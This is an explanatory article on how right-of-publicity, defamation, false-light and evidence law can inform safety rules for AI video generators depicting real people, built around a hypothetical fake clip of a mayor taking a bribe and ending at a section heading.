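# Using likeness law and evidence law to set safety rules for realistic AI video of real people

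## What the law asks and where a generator's rules can act

AI video generators produce new footage from a written description (a prompt), a photograph, a sound recording or an existing clip. Many can show an identifiable person (a real individual whom viewers can recognise by face, voice, name or context) doing something that person never did. Courts dealt with the underlying problems long before the technology existed, when advertisers used famous people's faces without permission, newspapers ran photographs under false captions, and litigants brought doctored recordings to trial. The doctrines judges developed in those cases now bear on the provider, the company that runs a generator, and on the host, the platform where someone publishes the finished video. Both have to write rules about real people, and the case law is the longest record available of which depictions do harm and why.

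### The doctrines in brief

In the United States, the right of publicity gives people control over the commercial use of their identity, including their name, likeness and voice. *Is This Real?* (Wiley Rein, 2026) observes that AI impersonation can often violate this right, because synthetic media often depends on viewers recognising a real person. Defamation law protects reputation. A person can sue over a published false statement of fact that harms their standing, if the publisher was at fault to the degree the law requires. False light protects people from the distress of being misrepresented to the public. The false impression must be highly offensive but need not damage the person's reputation, and only some states recognise the claim. In evidence law, authentication protects the accuracy of a court's findings by requiring a party who offers a video as an exhibit to present evidence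 that it is what they say it is.

US likeness law is mostly state law, so the same clip may be unlawful in one state and lawful in another. The Wiley Rein lawyers describe a growing set of statutes that impose civil and criminal liability for AI content replicating a person's identity, and a separate body of law on candidates and political advertising, with examples from New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech limits all of these laws. It applies to private lawsuits as well as criminal statutes, because a court that awards damages is exercising government power. It leaves considerable room for unflattering, invented and unauthorised depictions of real people, especially public officials.

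### Public video generators at the end of 2026

A convincing ten-second clip now costs less than a dollar. On 25 November 2026 the Chinese company Sand.ai released MAGI-2, which makes up to 30 seconds of high-definition video in one pass. The technology outlet 智东西 reported in *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026) that MAGI-2 costs half a yuan per second and accepts up to 20 reference files, mixing pictures, video and audio. It also reported that the model ranked first in the world at animating a still image on the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where people vote between clips without knowing which model made them. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which Nangia announced in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), generates and edits 15-second clips. Sound is now standard, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), and at least one of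 the three best-rated models has open weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines.

Research on viewers lags some months behind these products, so the published figures probably overstate how well people can spot current generated video. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, muted five-second clips of a single person speaking. The volunteers recognised 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the generated ones. The second figure is better than guessing, because the same people called only 24.0% of the real clips fake and would call a generated clip with no visible flaw fake about as often. They apparently noticed nothing wrong in the clips that LTX 2.3, an open-weight model, had animated from the first frame of a real video, since they flagged only 25.2% of them. For Grok Imagine 1.0, the figure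 was 76.5%.

The LTX result matters here because animating a photograph is the obvious way to depict a particular person, but other work suggests the opposite. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), a study of historical, film and nature scenes, found that 87 participants recognised 79% of clips animated from an image as AI-generated, but only 43% of clips made from text alone. The tool and the subject seem to matter more than the method. Detection software helps little, since the best of nine detectors in the DF26 tests averaged 72.7 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Rule-writers should assume that ordinary viewers will take many generated clips for real.

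### The mayor and the envelope

Suppose that a user asks a public generator for a photorealistic ten-second clip in which a sitting mayor, whom the prompt names, takes an envelope of cash from a builder. No such meeting took place, and the mayor has not agreed to appear. The prompt contains nothing about what the clip is for. Four later uses are possible:

- A company that sells security cameras runs it as an advertisement.
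- Someone posts it as leaked footage.
- A comedian puts it in a sketch, with a label stating that AI made the scene.
- A party to a lawsuit offers it as an exhibit, claiming that it is a genuine recording.

The footage is identical in each case, but the main legal question differs. The advertisement uses the mayor's face to sell cameras, which raises the right of publicity. The leaked-footage post accuses a named official of a crime, so the main concern is defamation, with false light a secondary concern in states that recognise that claim. The sketch has a strong claim to First Amendment protection because viewers who read the label have no reason to think they are watching a real bribe. In the lawsuit, the judge must decide whether the party offering the clip has shown enough to support the claim that it is genuine.

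Nor do the uses stay apart. Anyone who downloads the comedian's sketch can crop out the label and post the remainder as a leak.

### Four points of action

A safety rule can apply to the request for a video, the generated file, its publication or a later dispute. The people applying the rule have different information at each stage.

When a request arrives, the provider can apply a refusal policy, the written rules for which requests its generator declines. It can also run a consent check, a procedure for establishing that the depicted person agreed. Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* describes one such check, in which a user aged 18 or over records their own face and voice and can then share the avatar so that friends or colleagues can put them in videos. Google Vids, a separate video editor, limits personal avatars to the account holder's own likeness, as Bonggolto reported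 in *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker* (2026). A mayor could use either feature to appear in a campaign video, but a stranger with the mayor's press photograph could not legitimately use either one to stage the bribe.

After generating a video, the provider can inspect the frames before releasing it to the user. This second check catches what the wording of a prompt conceals, such as when a user uploads a photograph of the mayor and asks for a video of "this man". *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used both kinds of check with its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, blocking prompts that contained explicit content or celebrity names and separately screening the finished images. The provider can also attach provenance, which is information about where a file came from and how it was changed. One form is a watermark, a signal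 in the picture or sound that software can detect later. Google turned on its SynthID watermark by default when it launched the first Gemini Omni model in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026). It also withheld the ability to edit speech. Restricting the tool itself in this way means the provider doesn't have to judge speech edits one at a time.

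Once a clip is published, the host can see its caption, account and early audience, and can label it, limit its spread or take it down. By then, however, sharing may have altered the file in ways that make automated detection harder. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, simulated what happens to generated clips as people pass them around on social media. Existing detection models, already fine-tuned for the task and tested in five configurations, flagged an average of 46.0% of generated clips before the simulation and 1.4% after the full simulation. A host that relies on analysing pixels will miss most generated clips that reach it in that condition.

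The last point at which rules can help is a dispute, such as a complaint from the mayor, a lawsuit, or a hearing about an exhibit. Someone must decide in advance which records to keep and who will respond. If the provider kept a log of the request, it may be able to show that its own generator made the "leaked" recording, and when.

Open-weight models remove the provider from most of this sequence. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual content. Users who downloaded it could switch the filter off, and Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms for such models "effectively unenforceable". The developer has influence mainly before release, when it chooses the training data and safeguards. After release, dealing with misuse falls mostly to the host and the courts.

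### Judging afterwards and deciding in advance

A provider can't simply copy the legal tests into its refusal policy, because those tests depend on facts that do not yet exist when the request arrives. A jury in the mayor's defamation case would examine one finished video, its caption, evidence about who watched it and what they believed, and testimony about what the person who posted it knew. Lawyers would have had months to collect all of this. When the user submits the prompt, nobody has posted the clip, used it to sell anything or offered it as evidence in court.

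The provider has the prompt, perhaps an uploaded picture, and the account's history. It can ask what the clip is for, but a person planning a hoax has an incentive to lie and say "comedy". It must also reply within seconds and treat all similar requests the same way.

Because a generator receives so many requests, even a small error rate can block many legitimate ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 of 100,000 requests for realistic clips of named officials come from people who intend to deceive. A filter that stops 95% of those requests and mistakenly stops 5% of the others would refuse 950 deceivers and 4,950 people who meant no deception, so more than four in five refusals would be mistakes. A court with the same error rate would wrongly harm far fewer people, because it hears only cases in which someone already claims an injury, and because the losing side can appeal.

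A generator's rule therefore has to rely on what the provider can observe when the video is made: whether the person is real, whether the scene is photorealistic, whether it shows a crime or nudity, and whether there is proof of consent. These are substitutes for the legal questions, so the rule will block some lawful videos and allow some that can be used to cause harm. A ban on realistic video of named officials committing crimes would block a comedian's sketch as well as a fake leak. It would allow a clip of a mayor having lunch with a builder, which a malicious caption could turn into much the same accusation. Only the host sees that caption, so a rule about captions belongs with the host.

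### Refusing more than the law forbids

A provider that is uncertain may decline requests that no court would have punished it for fulfilling. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a private company that refuses to make a satirical clip of a mayor violates nobody's constitutional rights. Its contracts and anti-discrimination law set some limits, but the choice is largely its own. Broad refusals are also simple to apply and easy to explain after a scandal.

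These rules also block lawful uses. The comedian cannot make the sketch, and a documentary maker cannot reconstruct a bribe that a court has already found to have happened. The rules limit research too. Shykula and colleagues wanted to test whether detectors could spot generated clips of officials at podiums. Platform restrictions led them to leave out that category for the four commercial generators in their study, so their results on official statements cover only open-weight models. The missing results would help a host recognise a fake statement by a mayor.

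How much safety broad refusals add depends on how many refused users go elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues argue that friction reduces harm even when determined people can get around it. They found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people, although researchers did get past some of its safeguards. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion, by contrast, became effective tools for making such images. This evidence may apply only partly to political hoaxes. A hoaxer needs only one good clip, and an open-weight model is now among the three best-rated generators, so switching tools means little loss of picture quality.

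## Checking whether a video exploits someone's identity

When a company uses the mayor clip to sell security cameras, it uses the mayor's face to attract customers. The right of publicity can make that unlawful even if every viewer knows the scene is invented.

### What a claimant has to prove

The California Court of Appeal set out the judge-made version of the right in *Ross v. Roberts* (2013), which the legal research company Alexi quotes. The claimant must prove that the defendant used their identity without consent, that the use brought the defendant an advantage, "commercially or otherwise", and that it caused an injury.

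Identity means whatever lets an audience recognise the person, which may be a face, a voice, a nickname or a combination of props. Consent has to cover the use the defendant made, so a singer who agrees to appear in a concert film has not agreed to advertise crisps. Advantage nearly always means selling something, although the words "or otherwise" allow for other benefits. The injury can be financial, such as the fee the person would have charged, or emotional, such as distress at seeming to endorse a product they despise. The claimant does not have to prove falsity, so a genuine photograph of the mayor could support a claim as well as a generated one.

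### California and New York compared

California's legislature added a statute in 1971 to complement the judge-made right. Its current text, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3344*, makes people liable for knowingly using someone else's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products, or to advertise or sell goods or services, without that person's prior consent.

New York's right of privacy comes only from statute. Federal judge Oetken (2025) explained in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* that the state's courts recognise no judge-made right of privacy, and that the legislature passed sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law to fill the gap. Section 50 (New York State Senate, *Right of privacy*, 2024) makes it a misdemeanor to use a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 51 (New York State Senate, *Action for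 injunction and for damages*, 2024) lets that person sue.

| | California, section 3344 | New York, sections 50 and 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Prior consent, in any form | Prior written consent |
| Knowledge | Liability requires knowing use | Knowing use is necessary only for exemplary (punishing) damages |
| Money | Actual damages or $750, whichever is greater, plus profits from the use; punitive damages possible; the loser pays the winner's legal fees | Damages for the injury suffered |
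| Court orders | Removal within two business days, unless the order sets another time | Injunction against further use |
| Exempt uses | News, public affairs, sports coverage and political campaigns | Newsworthy uses and matters of public interest |

The difference over knowledge matters when nobody intended a resemblance. A generator asked for "a friendly plumber" may produce a face that customers take for a real plumber in Buffalo. An advertiser who did not know the plumber existed has a good defense to a claim under section 3344. In New York, the plumber could still seek compensation and an order stopping the advertisement if a court accepted the generated face as the plumber's likeness.

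Both states protect people who are not famous. In *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts* (1984), New York's highest court allowed a claim by a woman and her young daughter after an advertiser used a photograph of them bathing in a stream to sell a cellulite treatment. The photographer had caught them from behind, with neither face visible, but the woman's husband recognised them. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), a federal judge in California let ordinary users sue after Facebook turned their "likes" into advertisements aimed at their friends. California's $750 minimum is most useful to people like these, who may struggle to prove what their endorsement is worth. However, section 3344 excludes people who appear in a photograph only as part of a crowd.

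Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana protect only identities with commercial value, which may exclude people who have never earned money from their identity.

State laws vary even more once a person has died. Wisconsin's statute covers only the living. In November 2020, New York's governor signed a law creating a right that lasts 40 years after death, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*. California's right lasts 70 years and Indiana's 100. Washington State gives ordinary people 10 years and people with commercially valuable identities 75. California also revised its law on the dead in 2025 to deal with digital replicas, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap. A provider with users across the country therefore can't assume a dead actor's face is free to use. It would need to know when the actor died and, in some states, where the actor lived.

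### Sound-alikes, robots and prompts that name no one

Long before AI, advertisers hired people to imitate celebrities. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), an advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a Ford commercial, but her agent declined. The agency then hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's recording as she could. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture.

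The federal appeals court that covers California held that section 3344 did not apply, because the voice in the commercial belonged to somebody else. It applied the judge-made right instead, because Midler was a professional singer with a distinctive and widely known voice, and the agency had deliberately imitated it to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

Tom Waits, a singer who refused on principle to make commercials, won a similar case in 1992. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay*, Frito-Lay's advertising agency had hired a musician known for his Waits impression to sing in a corn chip commercial. The jury awarded Waits $100,000 for the market value of his services, $200,000 for injury to his peace, happiness and feelings, and $2 million in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld those awards, so the right protects a person's choice not to sell their identity as well as its market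 value.

In *White v. Samsung* (1992), a printed advertisement for video recorders used a robot rather than a human imitator. The robot wore a wig, gown and jewellery and stood beside a letter board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, the game show that Vanna White co-hosted. The court agreed with Samsung that the robot was not White's "likeness" under section 3344, but let the judge-made claim go to trial because the details together pointed only to her, even if each might fit many people. White won $403,000, although nobody could have mistaken the robot for her. Judge Alex Kozinski, who wanted a larger panel to rehear the case, objected that the decision gave celebrities control over anything that reminds the public of them, and so left later creators with less to work with.

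New York's courts interpret identity more narrowly. In *Lohan v. Take-Two Interactive* (2018), the state's highest court accepted that a computer-generated image can count as a portrait. But it rejected the actress Lindsay Lohan's claim over a character in *Grand Theft Auto V* because the character looked like a generic young woman at the beach. Oetken noted that New York courts have also consistently dismissed claims over characters with fictitious names who merely share some traits with a real person. White's claim over the robot would probably have failed in New York.

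Under the Californian cases, a generator can produce an unlawful advertisement from a prompt that names no one. The prompt "A gravel-voiced bluesman growls about corn chips" might produce a voice that sounds like Waits. A filter that searches prompts for celebrity names would not have stopped any of the three advertisements if their makers had described what they wanted without naming anyone. Comparing the finished voice or face with those of known people could catch a close imitation, but it would miss the robot, whose resemblance to White came from the costume and the set.

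A sensible refusal policy would cover close imitation of a face or voice and leave videos that evoke a person only through their setting to the advertiser's lawyers. States disagree about evocation, and a rule against reminding viewers of somebody would block a lot of ordinary comedy. The provider can still keep prompt logs as evidence. A series of prompts asking for an ever closer match to one performer could help show that the imitation was deliberate, as the agency's instructions to the singer did in Midler's case.

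### Taking a whole performance

*Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977) concerned the broadcast of an entire performance rather than a false endorsement. In 1972, a television reporter filmed Hugo Zacchini's whole human cannonball act at an Ohio fair after Zacchini had asked him not to. The station showed the roughly 15-second film on that night's news with a friendly commentary. The US Supreme Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment did not protect the station from liability. People who had watched the whole act at home had less reason to pay to see it, and the majority compared Zacchini's interest to the interests that patent and copyright law protect.

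The decision depended on the broadcast of a complete act, so it gives performers little help against a short extract or an ordinary news report. The closest request to a video generator would be to reproduce an existing act from start to finish. For example, a user might upload a recording of a juggler's routine and ask for the same routine against a new background. MAGI-2's 30-second clips are long enough to show Zacchini's act twice. It is less clear how the decision applies to a generated stunt that Zacchini never performed. The video would use his identity and might compete with his live shows, but the Court was considering the taking of an act he had actually performed.

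### Cloned voices and the "Bron" advertisement

Cloning software can imitate a voice without a sound-alike singer. *Lehrman v. Lovo* began when two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr to buyers who did not reveal that they worked for Lovo, a text-to-speech company. Judge Oetken had to treat the actors' allegations as true at that early stage of the case. They alleged that Lehrman received $1,200 after the buyer promised to use his recordings only for research, and that Sage received $400 for what the buyer called test scripts for internal use. The actors later heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo had been offering clones of their voices to its subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

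Oetken dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. Copyright in a sound recording does not prevent someone from making a new recording that imitates it, so new sentences in a cloned voice did not infringe. The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, noted that Lovo still faced claims under the right of publicity, contract law and consumer protection law.

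On the right of publicity, Lovo argued that sections 50 and 51 did not cover digital replicas of living people, because New York had passed a separate law on replicas of the dead. Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already applied those sections to computer-made images of living people, and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "picture". The stage names did not help Lovo either, because the actors alleged that it had copied their whole voices and not just a few traits such as pitch. Oetken read "voice" more broadly than the Midler court, which held that an imitation was not the singer's "voice" under section 3344. A Californian judge might treat a clone differently from an imitation, since software builds a clone from recordings of the claimant, whereas Ford's agency had used another woman's voice.

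Lehrman and Sage had agreed to be recorded and were paid for it. The dispute is about what the recordings were for, so a consent record would have needed to state the purpose to settle it. Lovo had also promised paying subscribers full commercial rights in what they made. Oetken held that the actors had adequately alleged that this promise was misleading, because subscribers who used the clones without the actors' written consent could be liable under New York law. A video provider runs the same risk if it promises users commercial rights in every clip, including clips of identifiable people.

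Time limits may protect a provider less than they protect the publisher of a photograph. Claims under section 51 expire after one year, usually counted from first publication. Oetken thought it plausible that a system which keeps producing new recordings in someone's voice republishes the offending material and so restarts the one-year period. He decided only that the claims could proceed, and Lovo had not raised a free speech defence.

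On 17 November 2026, the basketball player LeBron James sued over a more conventional advertisement. He accuses the makers of a sports-betting app of deliberately violating his publicity rights by calling it "Bron" and marketing it with AI-generated images of him, according to CBS News' *LeBron James sues makers of AI sports-betting app*. In the advertisement, a figure with James's tattoos, voice and number 23 jersey sits in a locker room and scrolls through the app, according to Gene Johnson's Associated Press report in The Akron Legal News. The developer, PlayVision, took the advertisement down after a letter from James's lawyers. By then, other accounts had reposted it and it had drawn about a million views, according to the complaint.

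James alleges a financial injury because he commands tens of millions of dollars for such endorsements and already has an exclusive agreement with the prediction market Polymarket. His lawyers also object that the figure was looking at bets on NBA games, which suggests that an active player gambles on his own league. An endorsement fee would not repair that harm, which overlaps with defamation. These claims remain allegations, and PlayVision's founders did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, although its chief executive had written on social media that the app would be renamed.

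### Property or dignity

Lawyers disagree about what the right of publicity is for, but many treat an identity as an asset. The right got its name in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps* (1953), a dispute between two chewing-gum companies over pictures of baseball players. A federal appeals court in New York held that a player could grant one company an exclusive right to his picture, which that company could enforce against its rival. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 683* (2025), an analysis of a California bill on court-ordered removal, likewise describes section 3344 as granting a "property right".

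If a likeness is treated as an asset, its owner can license it, sell it or leave it to heirs, and a court can measure harm by the market price. That gives performers something to bargain with, but it may also let them sign their likeness away. A young actor who assigns all rights in a digital double to a studio could lose any say in what the double advertises. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor, criticises such transfers in *The Right of Publicity* (2018) because they take away people's control of their own identities.

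Others see the right as protection of dignity, and New York's history supports them. In 1902 the state's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had used in its advertising without her permission. She had no endorsement business to lose, but *A Historical Retrospective on New York’s Right of Publicity Law* quotes her complaint that she had "suffered a severe nervous shock". It also recounts how public outcry led the legislature to act in 1903. In *Cohen*, the judges likewise held that the statute protects a person's identity and "not merely a property interest". The Waits jury also awarded more for the harm to the singer's feelings than for the value of his services.

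Dignity better explains why a fake can be wrong when nobody is selling anything. 404 Media's *LeBron James' Lawyers Send Cease-and-Desist to AI Company Making Pregnant Videos* reported that in 2025 James's lawyers sent a letter to the makers of an AI tool that people had used to create videos of him pregnant. A claim for lost endorsement fees is a poor fit for such videos because the main complaint is humiliation.

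A likeness right based on dignity is hard to limit. If every unwanted depiction counted as an injury, a mayor could object to a truthful re-enactment as readily as to a hoax, and only speech defences would distinguish the two. The commercial-use requirement is crude, but a judge can apply it without deciding whether a video is respectful. For someone writing a generator's rules, the dispute between the dignity and property views matters most when a company claims to own a performer's rights. On the property view, the company's permission is enough. The safer rule is to also require the performer's own agreement to the particular use, since a contract signed years earlier is weak evidence of what the performer would accept today.

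### The European right to one's own image

Much of continental Europe bases likeness law on dignity. Under a German law of 1907, anyone who distributes or publicly displays a person's portrait needs that person's consent, even if the use isn't commercial. The law makes exceptions, notably for pictures from contemporary history, but they don't apply when the person has a stronger legitimate interest. The European Court of Human Rights treats control over one's image as part of the right to private life. In *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), it ruled that German courts had failed to protect Princess Caroline of Monaco from magazines that printed photographs of her daily life, even though the photographs were genuine and weren't used in advertising.

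In 2005, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided a case closer to the problem of deepfakes. A business magazine had satirised Ron Sommer, the head of Deutsche Telekom, with an obvious montage that put a photograph of his head on another man's body. It had also slightly stretched his face, which was not obvious. The court held that a hidden alteration like this can violate personality rights even if it is not unflattering, because viewers trust a photograph to show what someone really looks like. On that reasoning, a realistic fake of a mayor at lunch could be wrongful even if it contained no advertisement or accusation.

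German law also protects the commercial value of a person's identity. In 1999 the Federal Court of Justice let Marlene Dietrich's heir claim damages for unauthorised commercial use of the late actress's name and picture. A provider that serves Germany therefore can't skip consent just because a video isn't used for advertising, even if section 3344 would allow it. England, by contrast, has no general image right. In 2015 Rihanna stopped the retailer Topshop from selling a T-shirt with her photograph on it, but only because the judges found that buyers were likely to think she had approved it.

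### The mayor in a camera advertisement

In California and New York, the camera company's advertisement meets the test easily. Viewers recognise the mayor's face, so the company has used the mayor's identity even if the caption omits the name. The mayor did not consent, and the company is using the clip to sell cameras. The mayor probably has no endorsement income to lose, but can point to distress and, in California, can claim at least $750 plus any profits from the clip. A mayor in Ohio or Pennsylvania might first have to prove that a local politician's identity has commercial value. A caption reading "AI dramatisation" would not defeat the claim, because the claim does not depend on anyone believing the scene.

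Small changes in how the video is used change the result. If a rival candidate ran the same ten seconds as a campaign advertisement, section 3344 would not require consent, because it exempts political campaigns. The mayor would have to rely on defamation law or the newer statutes on political deepfakes. A commentary video about the mayor also does not become an advertisement merely because a sponsor paid for it. Liability under section 3344 depends on how directly the use of the mayor's face is connected with the sponsorship.

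A provider can check only some of these facts in advance:

| Fact that matters | What the provider can know when the prompt arrives |
|---|---|
| The video depicts a real person | Often clear from a name, an uploaded photograph or a voice recording; uncertain from a description alone |
| Viewers will recognise that person | Likely for a public figure; for a private person, perhaps only friends and family could tell |
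| The person consented to this use | Only if the provider has checked with that person; a user's ticked box is just a claim |
| The use is commercial | Sometimes apparent from a slogan, a product picture or an advertising template |
| Which state's or country's law applies | The user's location, perhaps, but not where the clip will run |
| The person suffers an injury | Nothing yet |

Commercial purpose is the least reliable of these signals because someone can request "a funny clip of the mayor" and later sell it to a camera company for an advertisement. A provider that requires consent only when a prompt mentions advertising will miss that sale, while requiring consent for every video of a real person would catch it but also block comedy made without the person's consent.

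## Checking whether a video tells a damaging falsehood

When someone posts the mayor clip as leaked footage, nobody is selling anything, so the right of publicity gives the mayor little help in most US states. The harm comes from what viewers now believe about the mayor, which defamation and false light law address.

### The elements of defamation in a video

A defamation claimant must prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, that the statement tends to harm their reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. Judges developed these elements mainly for words, but they have applied them to likenesses for more than a century. In *Monson v Tussauds* (1894), a London waxworks displayed a figure of Alfred Monson, with a gun, next to its Chamber of Horrors soon after a Scottish jury found a murder charge against him "not proven". England's Court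 of Appeal accepted that a wax figure could be libellous.

The statement must be about the claimant, although it need not name them. Princess Irina Youssoupoff won £25,000 in *Youssoupoff v MGM* (1934) over a film in which Rasputin seduces or rapes a "Princess Natasha", because viewers who knew her history could take Natasha for her. A statement about a group is harder to connect with one person. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that criticism of a city's police was not automatically criticism of the commissioner in charge of them. A generated clip of anonymous officers beating a protester is therefore probably not a statement about the police chief, unless it shows the chief's face.

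Courts compare the "gist" or "sting" of a statement with the truth and ignore minor errors, so a video is not false in the legal sense merely because it is synthetic. If the mayor really did take cash from that builder, a generated re-enactment would be substantially true, and a defamation claim would probably fail even if the poster passed the clip off as genuine. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to invented quotations in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). Readers take words inside quotation marks to be the speaker's own, but an altered quotation counts as false only if the change materially affects its meaning. By analogy, software that adds a confession to the mayor's speech creates an actionable falsehood, but software that only removes a stumble does not.

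Sending the clip to one person other than the mayor, even the mayor's spouse, counts as publication. As for harm, EPGD Law's *Unbothered, But Not Unprotected* explains that some accusations are defamatory "per se", so the claimant doesn't have to prove a specific financial loss. These include accusations of crime and professional dishonesty, and a video of a bribe falls under both.

### When footage implies a provable fact

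In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), an Ohio sports columnist wrote that everyone at a wrestling match knew in their hearts that the coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath about a brawl there. The newspaper argued that this was opinion. The Supreme Court declined to give opinions a separate constitutional exemption and asked whether a reasonable reader could take the column to imply a claim that could be proved true or false. The accusation of perjury met that test, because a court could compare Milkovich's testimony with other evidence. Adding "in my opinion" would not have helped, since the phrase can still imply that the speaker knows damaging facts.

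A photorealistic video of a mayor taking a bribe from a builder easily meets the test, because the mayor either met the builder and took the envelope or didn't. A clip of the mayor with horns and a forked tail makes no such factual claim, and one of the mayor accepting a plain envelope is ambiguous. A caption such as "Draw your own conclusions" would make the ambiguous clip more accusatory, because it implies that there is something to conclude.

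Defamation law is more lenient toward commentary on someone else's footage. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Gets Defamation Suit Tossed After Man Wrongly Identified* (2026) reported that a Texas appeals court ended a suit over a 2023 post in which Elon Musk wrongly identified a man as a participant in a brawl. The judges treated the post as an opinion based on assumed facts that were not themselves defamatory. A person who writes "looks like the mayor to me" over a blurry recording might use the same defence. It poorly suits someone who fabricates a clear recording, because the damaging fact comes from the fabricated scene itself.

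### What the publisher knew

The fault requirement depends mainly on who the claimant is. L.B. Sullivan, a Montgomery commissioner, had won $500,000 in Alabama over a civil rights advertisement in the *New York Times* with several small errors, such as how many times the police had arrested Martin Luther King. The Supreme Court overturned the award and required public officials to prove actual malice in suits about their official conduct. Actual malice means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false, or with reckless disregard of whether it is. It does not depend on spite. The *Times* had articles in its files that contradicted the advertisement, but the Court considered the failure to check them negligence at most.

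The Court extended the rule to public figures in 1967 and explained recklessness a year later in *St. Amant v. Thompson*. To be reckless, a publisher must actually have had serious doubts about whether the story was true. Failing to investigate doesn't prove such doubts, but a jury may disbelieve a publisher who claims good faith after inventing a story or relying entirely on an unverified anonymous telephone call.

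*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) set a lower bar for private people who sue for defamation. A magazine had falsely called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a "Leninist" and implied that he had a criminal record. The Court treated him as a private person because, although he was well known in some circles, he had not sought a public role in the controversy. It let states choose their own standard of fault for cases brought by private people, as long as they required some fault.

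| Claimant and subject | Fault needed for proven losses | Fault needed for presumed or punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure, on a public matter | Actual malice, by clear and convincing evidence | Actual malice |
| Private person, on a matter of public concern | Whatever the state requires, usually negligence | Actual malice |
| Private person, on a purely private matter | Usually negligence | States may allow them without actual malice |

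Many claims fail on the top row. Judy Sheindlin, television's Judge Judy, sued over tabloid articles after a reporter wrongly identified her in a documentary series about the Menendez brothers. Bloomberg Law's *Court Kills 'Judge Judy' Defamation Suit Over Tabloid Articles* (2026) reported that a federal court found she had not adequately alleged actual malice. Mealey's' *Dismissal Order Amended In Trump $10B Wall Street Journal Defamation Suit* (2026) reported the same defect in President Trump's suit over a birthday card he allegedly sent to Jeffrey Epstein, although the dismissal left him free to try again.

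Generated video changes how this standard works in practice. A newspaper that misidentifies someone can plead an honest mistake, but the maker of a fake bribery video knows that no camera recorded the bribe. The maker's best defence is that they never meant viewers to take the scene as fact. Viewers in the DF26 tests mistook nearly half of the generated clips for real ones, so many people who repost a good fake will honestly believe it is real, and a public official can't recover damages from them.

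### What false light adds

The standard definition of false light is in section 652E of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. The defendant must publicise something that puts the claimant in a false light, and a reasonable person must find the falsehood highly offensive. The defendant must also know that the material is false and that it creates a false impression, or recklessly disregard both. Publicity means reaching the public at large or enough people that the matter is bound to become public, so a private message to the mayor's spouse would not qualify.

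The claimant can sue without having lost anyone's respect. The *Restatement* gives the example of a war hero whose film biography includes an invented romance. He can sue if the film-maker knew the romance never happened, even if audiences admire him as much as ever.

*Time v. Hill* (1967) involved a similarly flattering falsehood. In 1952, three escaped convicts held James Hill's family hostage in their Pennsylvania home and let them go unharmed. A violent novel about a family held hostage became a play, and *Life* magazine photographed the actors re-enacting scenes in the Hills' former house. The magazine presented the play as the family's own experience. The photographs showed a daughter biting a captor's hand and the father bravely trying to save his family, neither of which had happened. The Hills had moved away to escape publicity. Hill won $30,000 under New York's privacy statute,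 but the Supreme Court ruled that liability for false reports on newsworthy matters requires actual malice, and it set the award aside because the jury instructions had not required that finding.

Margaret Cantrell proved actual malice. Some months after her husband died in a bridge collapse in West Virginia, a Cleveland newspaper sent a reporter and a photographer to her home. She was out, so they spoke to her children, but the article described her expression and implied that the reporter had met her. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld her $60,000 award against the reporter and the publisher because the reporter must have known that he had not seen her. It cleared the photographer, whose pictures were accurate. A fake video interview with a grieving widow could meet the same test today, even if it made her look sympathetic. The Court did not decide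 whether states could let private people win without proving actual malice, and courts still differ.

The claim also covers humiliating fakes. In *Peoples Bank & Trust v. Globe International* (1992), a supermarket tabloid had used a photograph of Nellie Mitchell, a 96-year-old Arkansas newspaper carrier, to illustrate an invented story about a 101-year-old carrier who quit because she was pregnant. The publisher argued that nobody could believe it. The jury rejected Mitchell's defamation claim but found for her on false light and emotional distress, and she eventually kept $1 million. The appeals court thought that readers might believe at least parts of the story, since the tabloid mixed true reports with inventions and didn't say which were which. Many short-video feeds also mix real and invented material without labeling it.

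### Large states that reject false light

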